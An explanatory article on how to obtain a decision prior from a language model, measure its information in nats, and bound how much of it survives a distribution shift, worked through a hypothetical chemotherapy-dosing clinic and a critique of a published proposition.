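# How much of a language model's prior information survives a distribution shift when decisions rest on it

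## Priors, information and distribution shift: the concepts needed

In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that a decision-maker holds before observing any outcome. A language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, can supply one. For example, a doctor can ask it which of several treatments suits a patient before anyone has tried them, and its answers are useful if they are right more often than chance. How useful they are depends on the patients, so a model that does well in one hospital may do worse in another. Statisticians call a change between the cases seen in testing and the cases met in use a distribution shift. Information theory provides a unit for measuring both the usefulness of the prior and the size of the shift.

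### The decision problem

A decision-maker faces a series of cases, each with K options. In each case exactly one option, B, is the best, and nobody knows B in advance. The language model is given a description of the case and recommends one option, M, before any outcome occurs. How to elicit a recommendation or a full set of probabilities from a model is a separate matter.

Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, set up this problem for 5-fluorouracil (5-FU), a chemotherapy drug for colorectal cancer. Their eight options are dose levels between 1,600 and 3,600 mg per square metre of body surface, and a dose succeeds if the patient's exposure to the drug falls inside a target window. In a German cohort of 434 patients that they cite, standard dosing by body surface put 20.3% of patients inside the window, 60.6% below it and 19.1%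 above it. Their prior comes from equations for how the body clears the drug, but the same definitions apply to a prior from a language model.

Suppose a clinic must choose among eight dose levels, each equally likely to be best for the next patient. In the population where the clinic tested its language model, the model named the best dose 85% of the time, and its errors were spread evenly over the other seven. If the model names dose 4, the clinic's prior for that patient is 85% on dose 4 and about 2.1% on each of the others. The clinic then starts treating a new population, where the model is right only 50% of the time and its errors are again spread evenly. The clinic and its figures are invented, and calculations that use them are not from a published source.

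### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a decision-maker is before hearing anything:

H(B) = −Σ p(b) ln p(b)

The sum runs over the options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If each of two doses is best for half the patients, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is one bit. If the first dose is best for 90% of patients, the entropy falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. The clinic's eight doses are equally likely to be best, so the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and a recommendation can carry at most that much information about which dose is best.

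Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the recommendation removes on average:

I(B; M) = H(B) − H(B | M) = Σ p(b, m) ln [ p(b, m) / (p(b) p(m)) ]

H(B | M) is the entropy of B that remains once M is known. In the earlier example of two equally likely doses, suppose the model is right 90% of the time whichever dose is best. Before the recommendation, the entropy is 0.693 nats. Afterwards, the decision-maker assigns 90% probability to one dose and 10% to the other, which leaves 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information between the recommendation and the truly best option. This mutual information is the prior information R.

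A model that was wrong 90% of the time on the same two doses would also score 0.368 nats, because anyone who knew its error rate could take the other dose. R therefore measures what a person could learn from the recommendations if they knew how the recommendations relate to the best option. Someone who misjudges that relation benefits less, and may do worse than they would without the recommendations.

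Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(b) ln [ p(b) / q(b) ]

If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. This matches the previous figure because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the decision-maker's beliefs after the recommendation and those before it.

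Swapping the two distributions changes the answer to D(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. The gap can be much larger, because the divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution allows an event to which the second assigns probability zero (MathWorld, *Relative Entropy*). Suppose a model made no errors in testing but errs in 10% of cases in use. With the test distribution first, the divergence is ln (1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. With the order reversed, it is infinite. Shufaro and colleagues put the training distribution first when they measure a shift, so their measure can be small even when the shift introduces a previously unseen error.

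### Three kinds of shift

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift in health data as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. This definition is broad, so it helps to ask which part of the joint distribution has changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes types of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes. The table adapts that scheme to recommendations, where X is the description of a case.

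| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed in the pure form | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cases that arrive | p(x) | p(b given x) | covariate shift |
| In how often each option is best | p(b) | p(x given b) | label shift, or prior probability shift |
| In the relation between recommendation and best option | p(b given m) | possibly both p(b) and p(m) | conditional shift; close to concept shift, a change in p(b given x) |

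In one kind of distribution shift, the inputs a model receives differ from those it learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three collections of intensive-care records, two at a time, on 48 measurements that vary during a patient's stay. Depending on the pair, between 18 and 29 of these differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. The comparison covered only the inputs, so it doesn't show whether patients with the same readings had the same outcomes in each collection.

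**How often each option is best.** *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 masses in the test data from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. Suppose a hypothetical model is right 90% of the time on both malignant and benign masses. Its accuracy would be 90% in all three datasets, but by the formula above its recommendation would carry about 0.37 nats at Duke, 0.29 at Emory and less than 0.01 in the iCAD data. Almost every mass in the iCAD data is malignant, so the entropy is only 0.03 nats and a recommendation can add very little information. The patients at Emory were also younger than those at Duke, and real shifts seldom change only how often each option is best.

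5-FU supplies an example of conditional shift, here a change in the relation between the recommendation and the best option. The enzyme DPD breaks down more than 80% of the drug. Patients with certain variants of the DPD gene, DPYD, clear the drug poorly and can suffer severe or fatal toxicity at a normal dose, so UK laboratories test for variants before treatment. Chan, Zhang and Pirmohamed (2024), in *DPYD genetic polymorphisms in non-European patients with severe fluoropyrimidine-related toxicity*, explain that the test covered four variants because the three key studies behind it all took place in European populations. Patients with none of the four received the normal dose. But the paper's review of 32 studies found relatively strong evidence linking severe toxicity to a fifth variant, c.557A>G, which occurs in people of African ancestry. For them, a test that found none of the four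 variants was therefore a less reliable basis for recommending the normal dose.

About 2% of people of African ancestry carry the fifth variant, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Chemotherapy treatment altered for patients following genomics testing scheme*. A change of that size is small in nats but may be fatal for the patients concerned, and none of the measures defined above accounts for how much harm a wrong option does. The laboratory in Manchester added the variant to its test on 22 September 2025 (Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, *Notification of changes to DPYD testing Sept2025*, 2025). By the end of April 2026, the trust had reported that the new test identified three patients at risk (Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, 2026).

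Such a prior can do worse than the method it replaces, as happened with warfarin, a drug against blood clots. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* describes the COAG trial, in which one group received doses guided by a genetic test limited to two variants of a gene, and another received doses guided by clinical information. Black patients in the genetic group spent less time in the therapeutic range than those in the clinical group. Later analysis found that ignoring variants common in people of African ancestry had led to significant overdosing.

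The boundary between the kinds of shift depends on what information the recommender has. Once a laboratory tests for the fifth variant, patients who carry it are a less common kind of case, and an increase in their share of the population is a shift in the cases that arrive. Without the test, these patients look like everybody else, and the increase appears as a change in the relation between recommendation and best dose. Shufaro and colleagues concede that their own model, if it does not take a patient's DPD status into account, is no better for someone who lacks the enzyme than any other prior based on population data.

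A change in the mix of cases can also produce a conditional shift without any change in medicine or biology. Suppose the clinic's model is right for 95% of straightforward patients and 45% of complicated ones. If 80% of patients in the first population are straightforward, the model is right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of the time. If only 10% are straightforward in the second, it is right 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50% of the time. The model is as good as before for each individual patient, but the clinic sees only a recommended dose, so its prior is now much less reliable. The clinic would not notice the change by counting how often each dose is recommended or turns out to be best, because each of the eight doses is still best for one patient in eight and the model still recommends each one time in eight.

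### The reference population

Formal results on distribution shift usually begin with a training distribution. Shufaro and colleagues can specify one in their simulations because they fit their dosing model to a calibration study of 2,000 simulated patients and can compute the best dose for each. A language model learns from text instead. That text may have discussed dosing in guidelines, textbooks, case reports and forum arguments, but it did not list patients with the best dose for each. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients, while a single guideline may cover millions of ordinary ones. Nobody could therefore write down the joint distribution of recommendation and best option over "the training population", even with the whole training text.

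The reference population, meaning the cases on which somebody measured how good the recommendations were, replaces the training distribution. The deployment population is the cases on which people then act. The divergence between the two is meaningful again, but it now measures how far the clinic's patients differ from the test patients rather than from the training text. The new patients may even resemble the training text more closely than the test patients did, in which case the recommendations could improve.

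The drawback of the substitution is that measuring R requires knowing the best option for every reference case, which ordinary medical records do not contain. As Shufaro and colleagues point out, a record shows how a patient responded to the dose given, which may not have been the best, but not how the patient would have responded to other doses. They use a simulation to find the best dose. A clinic without one would need another standard, such as specialists' judgement, and its value of R would be only as reliable as that standard.

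### Regret and Thompson sampling

Regret is the total reward lost over a series of decisions by not choosing the best option. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) defines it for a slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown average rate. The dosing problem has the same form, with a treatment cycle in place of a pull. If the best option succeeds 90% of the time and a decision-maker chooses, for ten rounds, one that succeeds 70% of the time, the expected regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2 successes. Bayesian regret is the average of expected regret over the cases the decision-maker might face.

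Thompson sampling is a rule for learning while deciding. At each step it chooses one option, picking each with the current probability that it is the best (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and then updates those probabilities based on the outcome. After a recommendation of dose 4, the clinic would first choose dose 4 with probability 85%, and each later outcome would raise or lower that probability. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) simulated the rule on three options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Within a thousand rounds it had settled on the best option in the vast majority of runs, and the average regret per round shrank towards zero. Shufaro and colleagues work with only twelve cycles of chemotherapy, so the starting probabilities matter a great deal.

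### The question

Prior information and regret are in this sense exchangeable. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) compares two agents on the same task. One has already incurred regret to gain its knowledge, and the other starts later but can consult an outside source such as a language model. The paper derives bounds on how much information the second agent needs to catch up. In that analysis the information is actually available, but a clinic that measured R in its reference population and now treats other patients cannot assume this. It needs to know how many of the R nats remain in the new population. The fall from 85% to 50% correct does not show this directly, because information does not change in proportion to accuracy. The size of the shift alone does not determine it either, although Proposition 3 of the 2026 paper shows that a shift of R/2 nats can be enough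 to halve R.

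## Obtaining a prior from a language model and measuring its information

A clinic that wants to use a language model as a prior first has to turn the model's text into probabilities, then measure how many nats of information they carry. The text alone doesn't show how much, because a confident answer can be wrong.

### Ways to obtain a prior

One method is to list the options in the prompt and read off the probability of each. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an option's name gives that option's score. Yan, Song and colleagues tried this in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2025) on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with up to 50 permitted actions at each step. They also let the same model, Qwen-1.5 7B, write freely and extracted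 an action from its text by a simple rule. On tasks such as putting a phone on an armchair, the free-text method succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 0% for the method using listed options.

The formula in the paper may explain part of this failure. It applies the exponential function to each action's probability, where one would expect it to use the log probability. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 1 and 2.72, so a near-certain action would get less than three times the weight of a near-impossible one. With 50 actions, the choice would be almost random. A clinic that reads token probabilities should rescale the probabilities themselves. It should also give the options short labels of equal length, such as single letters, because each extra token lowers an option's score.

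Yan and colleagues drew five free-text proposals from the language model at each step and trained a separate program to estimate which was worth most. Success on the household tasks rose from 19% to 62%, and to 80% when that program learned from recorded games. In a text version of Overcooked, a cooking game with up to eight actions, their method learned from about 1,000 recorded steps how to deliver a salad. The same learner without the model's proposals still failed after about 12,000. The language model could not make the salad when it proposed only one action per step, so some of the useful information was in its second to fifth proposals.

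Sampling many answers and counting them also gives probabilities, but the counts can mislead. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) examines a chained version of this method, borrowed from psychology. The experimenter shows the model the results of ten coin flips and asks how many heads to expect in 100, then simulates ten flips of a coin with the predicted share of heads and repeats the question. If the model updates its beliefs correctly and draws each answer at random from them, the distribution of its answers converges to its prior.

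This reasoning fails if a model merely returns the observed share. Shown seven heads in ten, such a model predicts 70 in 100. Chance then moves the share up and down until a sample is all heads or all tails, after which the share stays fixed. A chain that starts at seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the model's prior favours completely biased coins. GPT-4o mini behaved this way, whereas the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet centred on one half wherever the chain began. Cui and Yu therefore advise running the chain from several starting values, because a real prior produces the same distribution each time. When they asked about life expectancy instead of coins, every model passed this test, including GPT-4o mini, so a pass on one question doesn't guarantee a pass on another.

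The model can also estimate how well each option would do, and a separate algorithm can use the estimates as its starting beliefs. *LLM-PriorCB* (ICML 2026) does this for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a description of each case and observes an outcome only for the option it chose. Before any decision, the language model estimates rewards for pairs of cases and options, and the method condenses these estimates into starting parameters for each option. The algorithm then runs without the language model, choosing the option with the highest optimistic estimate and learning from the result. On film ratings and a set of tasks for AI assistants, it had less regret than a comparable algorithm without the prior. It also did better than a language model that chose the options directly. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues also consider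 it often suboptimal to let the model choose directly, and instead have it predict rewards for Thompson sampling.

The idea dates to at least 2024, when *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* used a language model to simulate people's preferences and pretrained a bandit on them. This reduced early regret by 14–17% in a simulated charity appeal and by 19–20% on the preferences of real people.

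A prior needs both an estimated reward and a measure of how much weight that estimate deserves. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) converts signals in the text of new online comments into Beta distributions. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a success rate with two numbers that act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Counts of 17 and 3 imply an average success rate of 85%, and so do counts of 1.7 and 0.3. After ten failures in a row, the average falls to 57% with the larger counts but to 14% with the smaller ones. Letting the language model choose this weight is risky. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes language models' reward predictions as noisy, inconsistent from round to round and poorly calibrated. Its method weights the predictions by their calibration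 and lowers the weight as real outcomes accumulate.

A statistician can also ask the language model directly for the parameters of a distribution. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT how strongly age, sex, cholesterol and three other variables affect the risk of heart disease. They asked each model for a mean and a standard deviation for every effect, with a justification. All three got the direction of every effect right. This method suits a statistical model with a few interpretable parameters, and experts can check each number. It is less suited to identifying the best dose for one patient.

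Finally, the language model can act first and leave a record for another program to learn from. Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, had Qwen 2.5 7B play the first ten episodes of six standard control tasks and small games, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A program that learns by trial and error trained on this record, then continued without the language model. It earned up to four times the total reward of a program that started from nothing. The language model did not have to play well, as long as its record covered the situations that a good strategy would reach. Records of random play were much less useful. In medicine, a clinic would have to carry out the model's untested choices on real patients before the second program could begin. Some outcomes would then already be known, so that program would not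 start from a prior in the sense used here.

The clinic in the running example takes a simpler approach, using only the dose the model recommends and ignoring any probability the model attaches to it. The 85% figure comes from the clinic's own tests. Shufaro and colleagues treat their dosing equations the same way. The equations recommend a dose based on a blood sample, and a table from the simulated calibration study converts that dose into probabilities for all eight doses.

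### From recommendations to nats

To measure R, the clinic needs reference cases with a known best dose. It should use the same model version, prompt wording and rule for extracting a dose from the answer in every case, because changing any of these may change the recommendations. It then counts how often each pair of recommended and best doses occurs, divides each count by the number of cases, and calculates the mutual information from these shares.

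Suppose the clinic has 5,600 reference cases, 700 for each best dose. Within each group of 700, the model names the right dose 595 times and each of the seven wrong doses 15 times. The combination "dose 4 recommended, dose 4 best" then makes up 595 of 5,600 cases, or 10.6%. If recommendations had nothing to do with the best dose, it would make up one case in 64, or 1.6%. Correct combinations are therefore 6.8 times as common as chance would make them. The same calculation for a wrong combination gives 0.171 times. Correct recommendations account for 85% of cases and wrong ones for 15%, so

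R = 0.85 ln 6.8 + 0.15 ln 0.171 ≈ 1.629 − 0.265 ≈ 1.365 nats.

The maximum is ln 8, or 2.079 nats, so a model that is right 85% of the time supplies 66% of the information that a perfect one would. For any number of options K and accuracy a, with all options equally likely to be best and errors spread evenly, the formula is

R = ln K + a ln a + (1 − a) ln [(1 − a)/(K − 1)].

R depends on the pattern of the model's errors as well as on its accuracy. At a given accuracy, R is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong doses. Suppose instead that the model is still right 85% of the time, but whenever it errs on a given best dose it names the same wrong dose, and that wrong dose is different for each best dose. A recommendation of dose 4 would then leave only two candidates, dose 4 and the one dose that the model sometimes mistakes for dose 4, and R would be 1.657 nats.

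R as defined here also measures only the information in the recommended dose. The model's full set of probabilities carries at least as much information as its top choice, and the Overcooked result suggests that it can carry much more. But measuring the information in the full set takes many more cases, because the clinic would have to learn what each set of probabilities means in practice.

Shufaro and colleagues measured R in their simulation, where the maximum is also ln 8. With a moderately precise blood test, the dosing equations supplied 0.42 nats. This fell to 0.18 nats with a noisier test and rose to 0.63 nats with an almost exact one. Compared with these equations, the invented clinic's language model is a very good prior.

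### Few cases and missing outcomes

In a small sample, the calculation overstates R on average. A model that picks among the eight doses at random has a true R of zero. But in 100 cases, some recommendations will coincide with some best doses more often than others by chance, and the formula counts this as information. Other samples can't offset the error with negative values, because mutual information is never negative. Averaged over many samples of 100 cases, the random model would score about 0.29 nats.

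The clinic's model has the same problem in a milder form. In 100 cases it makes about 15 errors, which can fall on any of 56 wrong combinations. Most of these combinations do not occur in the sample, so the errors look more regular than they are. The estimate would average about 1.55 nats, while the true value is 1.365. With 1,000 cases the excess shrinks to about 0.03 nats. When every combination occurs several times, the excess is roughly (K − 1)²/(2n) for n cases.

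A clinic can check for this by shuffling the recommendations among the patients, which destroys any real relation, and computing R again. This gives the score a useless model would get on a sample of that size. Subtracting that score would overcorrect here, because the excess for the clinic's model is 0.19 nats, not 0.29.

It may be better to assume that errors spread evenly and estimate only the accuracy. If the model is right in 85 of 100 cases, the true accuracy plausibly lies between 78% and 92%, and the formula above gives an R between about 1.1 and 1.6 nats. This range is wide because the sample is small. If the errors follow a pattern, this method understates R, which is safer than overstating it.

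Adding cases helps only if the best option in each is known, and medical records don't include the outcomes of the seven doses that a patient did not receive. To measure their model's error outside simulation, Shufaro and colleagues would need a reference model to supply those outcomes, and any error in the reference model would affect the measurement.

Randomised records solve only part of the problem. If a trial assigned doses at random, an analyst could check how patients fared when their assigned dose matched the recommendation. With eight doses, this would keep about one patient in eight. It would show how often the recommended dose succeeded, but not how often it was the best, because a dose can succeed without being the best. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* notes that large randomised records are expensive to collect and uses conjoint surveys instead, in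 which people choose between described alternatives. These surveys record the preferred option for every question, but this works only where a person's stated preference is what counts as best.

The choice of reference standard can also make a language model's prior seem more informative than it is. If specialists decide which dose was best using the same guidelines the model learned from, the model will agree with them even where the guidelines are wrong. The clinic would count that agreement as information about the best dose.

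### Confidence and information

Since the best option is so hard to observe, it is tempting to judge a prior by how confident the model is. Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour one answer. One way to measure it is the KL divergence of the answer distribution q from the uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability:

D(q‖uniform) = ln K − H(q).

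This needs no outcomes. A model that puts 85% on one of eight doses and about 2.1% on each of the others scores 1.365 nats, which equals the clinic's R. The match requires that each dose be best equally often and that the probabilities be calibrated, meaning that answers given 85% probability are right 85% of the time, and likewise for every other value.

Without calibration, confidence and information can differ widely. A model that put 99% on dose 4 for every patient would have 2.00 nats of confidence, but its recommendations would carry no information because they never vary. A shift in the population can also cause such a difference. If the clinic's model still puts 85% on one dose for each patient in the new population, but that dose is right only half the time, its confidence stays at 1.365 nats while the information falls.

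Shufaro and colleagues used this measure of confidence in *On Bits and Bandits*, in an experiment on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test set covering many school and university subjects. A small language model answered first, and a rule then determined whether to consult a larger model. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each consultation subtracted 0.1. To apply the rule, the experimenters converted the small model's scores for the letters A to D into probabilities and computed their divergence from uniform, which can be at most 2 bits. They set a threshold so that the rule sent questions to the larger model exactly as often as a policy that chose questions at random.

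The table shows the average regret over 200 questions, for ten sets of questions, with Mixtral 8x7B as the larger model.

| Small model | Half of questions to larger model: at random | Half: by confidence | 70% to larger model: at random | 70%: by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 | 36 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 44.5 | 38 | 35.6 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 44.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 27.0 |

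The confidence rule did better in every comparison, by between 7% and 21%. Consulting the larger model every time did even better, with a regret of 18.2 in the Mistral series, so the rule is useful only when calls to the larger model are limited. As the share of questions sent to the larger model rises, the rule's advantage grows for Mistral but shrinks for Gemma, from 6.5 points at half the questions to 3.6 at 70% and about 1 at 90%. The Gemma results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that the advantage grows with that share.

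As printed, the rule sends a question to the larger model when the divergence is above the threshold, which is when the small model is most confident. This is probably a mistake. Confident answers are usually more likely to be right, so sending those questions to the larger model should do worse than chance, but the reported results are better.

The experiment supports using confidence to rank questions, but it does not test whether the number of bits is correct. Because the threshold depended on a quota, halving every score would have sent the same questions to the larger model. All the questions also came from one test set, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold in a different population.

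A model's confidence in its stated prior can be just as misleading. Riegler and colleagues asked each model for two sets of priors, one narrower and one wider, and for its confidence in each. All three models favoured the narrower set, with 60% to 65% confidence. They then measured how far each set diverged from estimates based on real patients. The wider set was closer for Claude, with an average divergence of 1.07 against 2.15 for the narrower set, and for Gemini, with 1.55 against 4.04. ChatGPT's narrower set was closer than its wider one, mainly because the wider one was so vague.

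### Stated probabilities and actual choices

A clinic may ask a model for probabilities in one prompt and for a recommendation in another, and the two may not agree. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this on simplified diagnosis tasks. They asked models for both the probability of a condition and a decision, then checked whether a nearly rational person who held that probability could have made those decisions. The test works without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for two groups of patients but recommends treatment much more often in the group that actually has the condition. Its decisions then contain information that its stated probabilities leave out, however it weighs the two errors. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, but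 they were small for the strongest models.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Capable models' stated probabilities were highly informative. In weaker models, the probability at which they switched actions depended on how the prompt described the choice, even when the descriptions were meant to be equivalent, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. The paper suggests treating stated probabilities as a useful indication of direction, because a model may not choose by computing that same probability and applying a rule to it.

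A model may also contain information that affects neither its stated probabilities nor its choices. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two trained versions of Gemma-2 9B on a task in which the model recommends one of three flights after seeing which flights a customer preferred earlier. The first version had learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal statistical reasoner, and the second had learned from the flights the customers chose. The first matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the model without either kind of training was close to chance.

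The researchers then estimated the customer's preferences from each network's internal activity and calculated the best flight directly from those estimates. This raised agreement with the ideal by only 2 percentage points for the imitator but by 9 points for the version that had learned from real choices, so the latter held information about the customer that was not fully used in its recommendations. When the researchers overwrote the internal representation of the preferences, the imitator's recommendations mostly changed as they should, but the other version's hardly did. These results come from one narrow task and fairly small models.

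R applies only to the output that the clinic tabulated. If the clinic tabulated the doses that the model names, it needs a new table if it later rewords the prompt or decides to act on the model's stated probabilities.

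## How much information a shift can erase

The clinic's recommendations carry 1.365 nats of information in the reference population, and a shift can lower that figure. In Proposition 3 of their paper on mechanistic priors, Shufaro and colleagues prove that a shift can remove half of a prior's information. They describe the shift as small, but it is not, and other shifts less than half its size remove more information.

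After a shift, R still measures what a clinic could learn if it knew how the recommendation now relates to the best option. A clinic that keeps using its old table therefore learns less than R.

### Proposition 3 and its proof

Let P be the joint distribution of the best option B and the model's recommendation M in the reference population, and let Q be their joint distribution in the deployment population. The size of the shift is D(P‖Q). The proof assumes that every option is best equally often, and the halving also requires that the model recommend every option equally often. The model must also be symmetric, meaning that H(M | B = b), the uncertainty about what it will recommend when b is best, is the same for every b. The clinic's model meets all these conditions.

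The proof then constructs a deployment population in which half of the information is gone. It splits the K options into two halves. The model recommends as before when the best option is in the first half, and picks one of the K options at random when it is in the second. In the clinic, patients whose best dose is 1 to 4 would still get the right recommendation 85% of the time, while those whose best dose is 5 to 8 would get a random dose, which is right 12.5% of the time.

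To find the size of this shift, the proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence, one of the standard properties listed in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020). The rule splits the divergence between two joint distributions into a part for B and an average part for M given B. The frequencies of the best options have not changed, so only the second part remains:

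D(P‖Q) = Σ p(b) D( p(m | b) ‖ q(m | b) )

For options in the untouched half, the divergence is zero. For the others, q(m | b) is uniform, and the divergence of any distribution from the uniform one is ln K minus its entropy. Because the recommender is symmetric, this gives the same value for every option in the randomised half, so

D(P‖Q) = ½ [ln K − H(M | B)] = ½R.

The last step holds because mutual information is symmetric, so R equals H(M) − H(M | B) as well as H(B) − H(B | M). H(M) is ln K when the model recommends each of the K options equally often.

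The remaining information follows from the same quantities. In the new population, H(M | B) is the average of its old value and ln K, while H(M) cannot exceed ln K. Therefore

After the shift, R is at most ln K − ½H(M | B) − ½ ln K = ½ [ln K − H(M | B)], which is half its value before the shift.

For the clinic, the shift is 0.682 nats, and at most 0.682 nats of the model's prior information survive. The exact amount is 0.594 nats. It is lower than the bound because the model now names doses 1 to 4 in 71% of cases, which reduces H(M) below ln 8.

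Without symmetry, one half of the options could account for more than half of the information. Randomising that half would erase more than R/2, but the shift would also be larger than R/2.

The printed proposition is weaker than the result its proof establishes. It bounds the remaining information by R/2 + (ln K)/2. Since R cannot exceed ln K, this bound is never below R, so it allows all of the information to survive. For the clinic, the bound is 1.72 nats, although the model started with only 1.365. The extra term probably comes from the case where the model recommends some options more often than others. In that case the proof gives R/2 + ½[ln K − H(M)], and dropping H(M) leaves the printed bound. But the proposition assumes uniform recommendations, which make the bracketed term zero and the bound R/2.

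### The size of the shift

A shift of R/2 can be large. Its maximum is (ln K)/2, or 1.04 nats for eight options, which it reaches when the model was always right in the reference population. After a shift of that size, half of the patients get a random dose, and accuracy falls from 100% to 56%.

The change doesn't look small in nats either. A divergence of 1.04 nats means that a case from the reference population is, as a geometric average, 2.8 times as probable there as in the deployment population. Erasing all of the information takes a shift of R nats, as shown below, and the shift in the proof is half that size. It also grows with the number of options, reaching 3.45 nats for a perfect model with 1,000 options.

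Shufaro and colleagues describe such a shift as "undetectable from training data alone". This is true of every shift, large or small, because training data contain no cases from the new population.

The proposition also shows only that such a shift exists, not how likely a clinic is to encounter one. A real change of population could leave R unchanged or even raise it. The proof uses no property of language models and applies equally to a symmetric recommender built from dosing equations, so the proposition alone gives no reason to prefer either kind of prior.

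### Smaller shifts that erase more

A simpler construction removes at least half of the information with a smaller shift. Suppose that for each patient a hidden coin toss, independent of the best dose, determines whether the clinic receives the model's real recommendation or a random dose. If the clinic could see the coin, it would gain R nats from half of the recommendations and nothing from the rest, or R/2 on average. Hiding the coin can't increase the information, so at most R/2 remains. Mathematically, mutual information is convex in the channel, the rule that links the best option to the recommendation.

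The KL divergence of this shift is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the number of options. Half of the recommendations are unchanged, so every combination of best dose and recommended dose is at least half as probable as before, and the logarithm of p/q is never above ln 2. The divergence also never exceeds R/2, because KL divergence is convex too. Mixing in noise therefore never requires a larger shift than the construction in Proposition 3.

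With eight options and a perfect model, an equal mixture is a shift of 0.575 nats and cuts R from 2.079 to 0.543. The construction in Proposition 3 requires a larger shift, 1.040 nats, and only cuts R to 0.909. The shifts differ much more in size with 1,000 options, where the equal mixture cuts R from 6.91 to 2.76 with a shift of 0.69 nats, while the construction in Proposition 3 requires 3.45 nats.

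Making only some recommendations random can also reduce R by more than their share. If a fraction λ of recommendations is random, the shift is at most −ln(1 − λ) nats and removes at least a fraction λ of R. For example, replacing 10% of a perfect model's recommendations with random doses is a shift of only 0.092 nats, but it reduces R by 22%, from 2.079 to 1.612.

The change in the running example is also of this kind. A fall in accuracy from 85% to 50%, with errors still spread evenly, is what the clinic would see if 48% of the recommendations became random. The size of the shift is

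D(P‖Q) = 0.85 ln (0.85/0.50) + 0.15 ln (0.15/0.50) = 0.451 − 0.181 = 0.270 nats,

and the information that remains is

R = ln 8 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln (0.5/7) = 2.0794 − 0.3466 − 1.3195 = 0.413 nats.

The model is still right for half of the patients, but 70% of its information is gone. The loss of 0.95 nats is three and a half times the size of the shift. Here are the clinic's figures for the different changes:

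| Change in the recommendations | Accuracy | Size of shift (nats) | R (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference population) | 85% | 0 | 1.365 |
| Random for every patient whose best dose is 5 to 8 (Proposition 3) | 48.75% | 0.682 | 0.594 |
| Random for half of the patients, whatever their best dose | 48.75% | 0.288 | 0.389 |
| Accuracy falls to 50%, with errors spread evenly (running example) | 50% | 0.270 | 0.413 |

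The two changes in the middle rows produce exactly the same accuracy. The change in Proposition 3 is more than twice as large but erases less information, because it leaves a learnable pattern. If the model recommends a dose between 5 and 8, there is still an 85% chance that the best dose lies in that range. When the random recommendations affect all patients alike, no such pattern remains.

No shift of 0.270 nats can leave the clinic with less than 0.413 nats of information if each dose remains best equally often. Take any such shift. Renumbering the doses gives other shifts of the same size that leave the same amount of information. Averaging over all renumberings can't increase the size or the remaining information, again because of convexity. The average has evenly spread errors, so its accuracy is at least 50%. It therefore leaves at least 0.413 nats, and so does the original shift.

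The clinic's R halves if accuracy falls from 85% to about 62%. That is a shift of 0.126 nats, less than a fifth of the 0.682 nats in Proposition 3.

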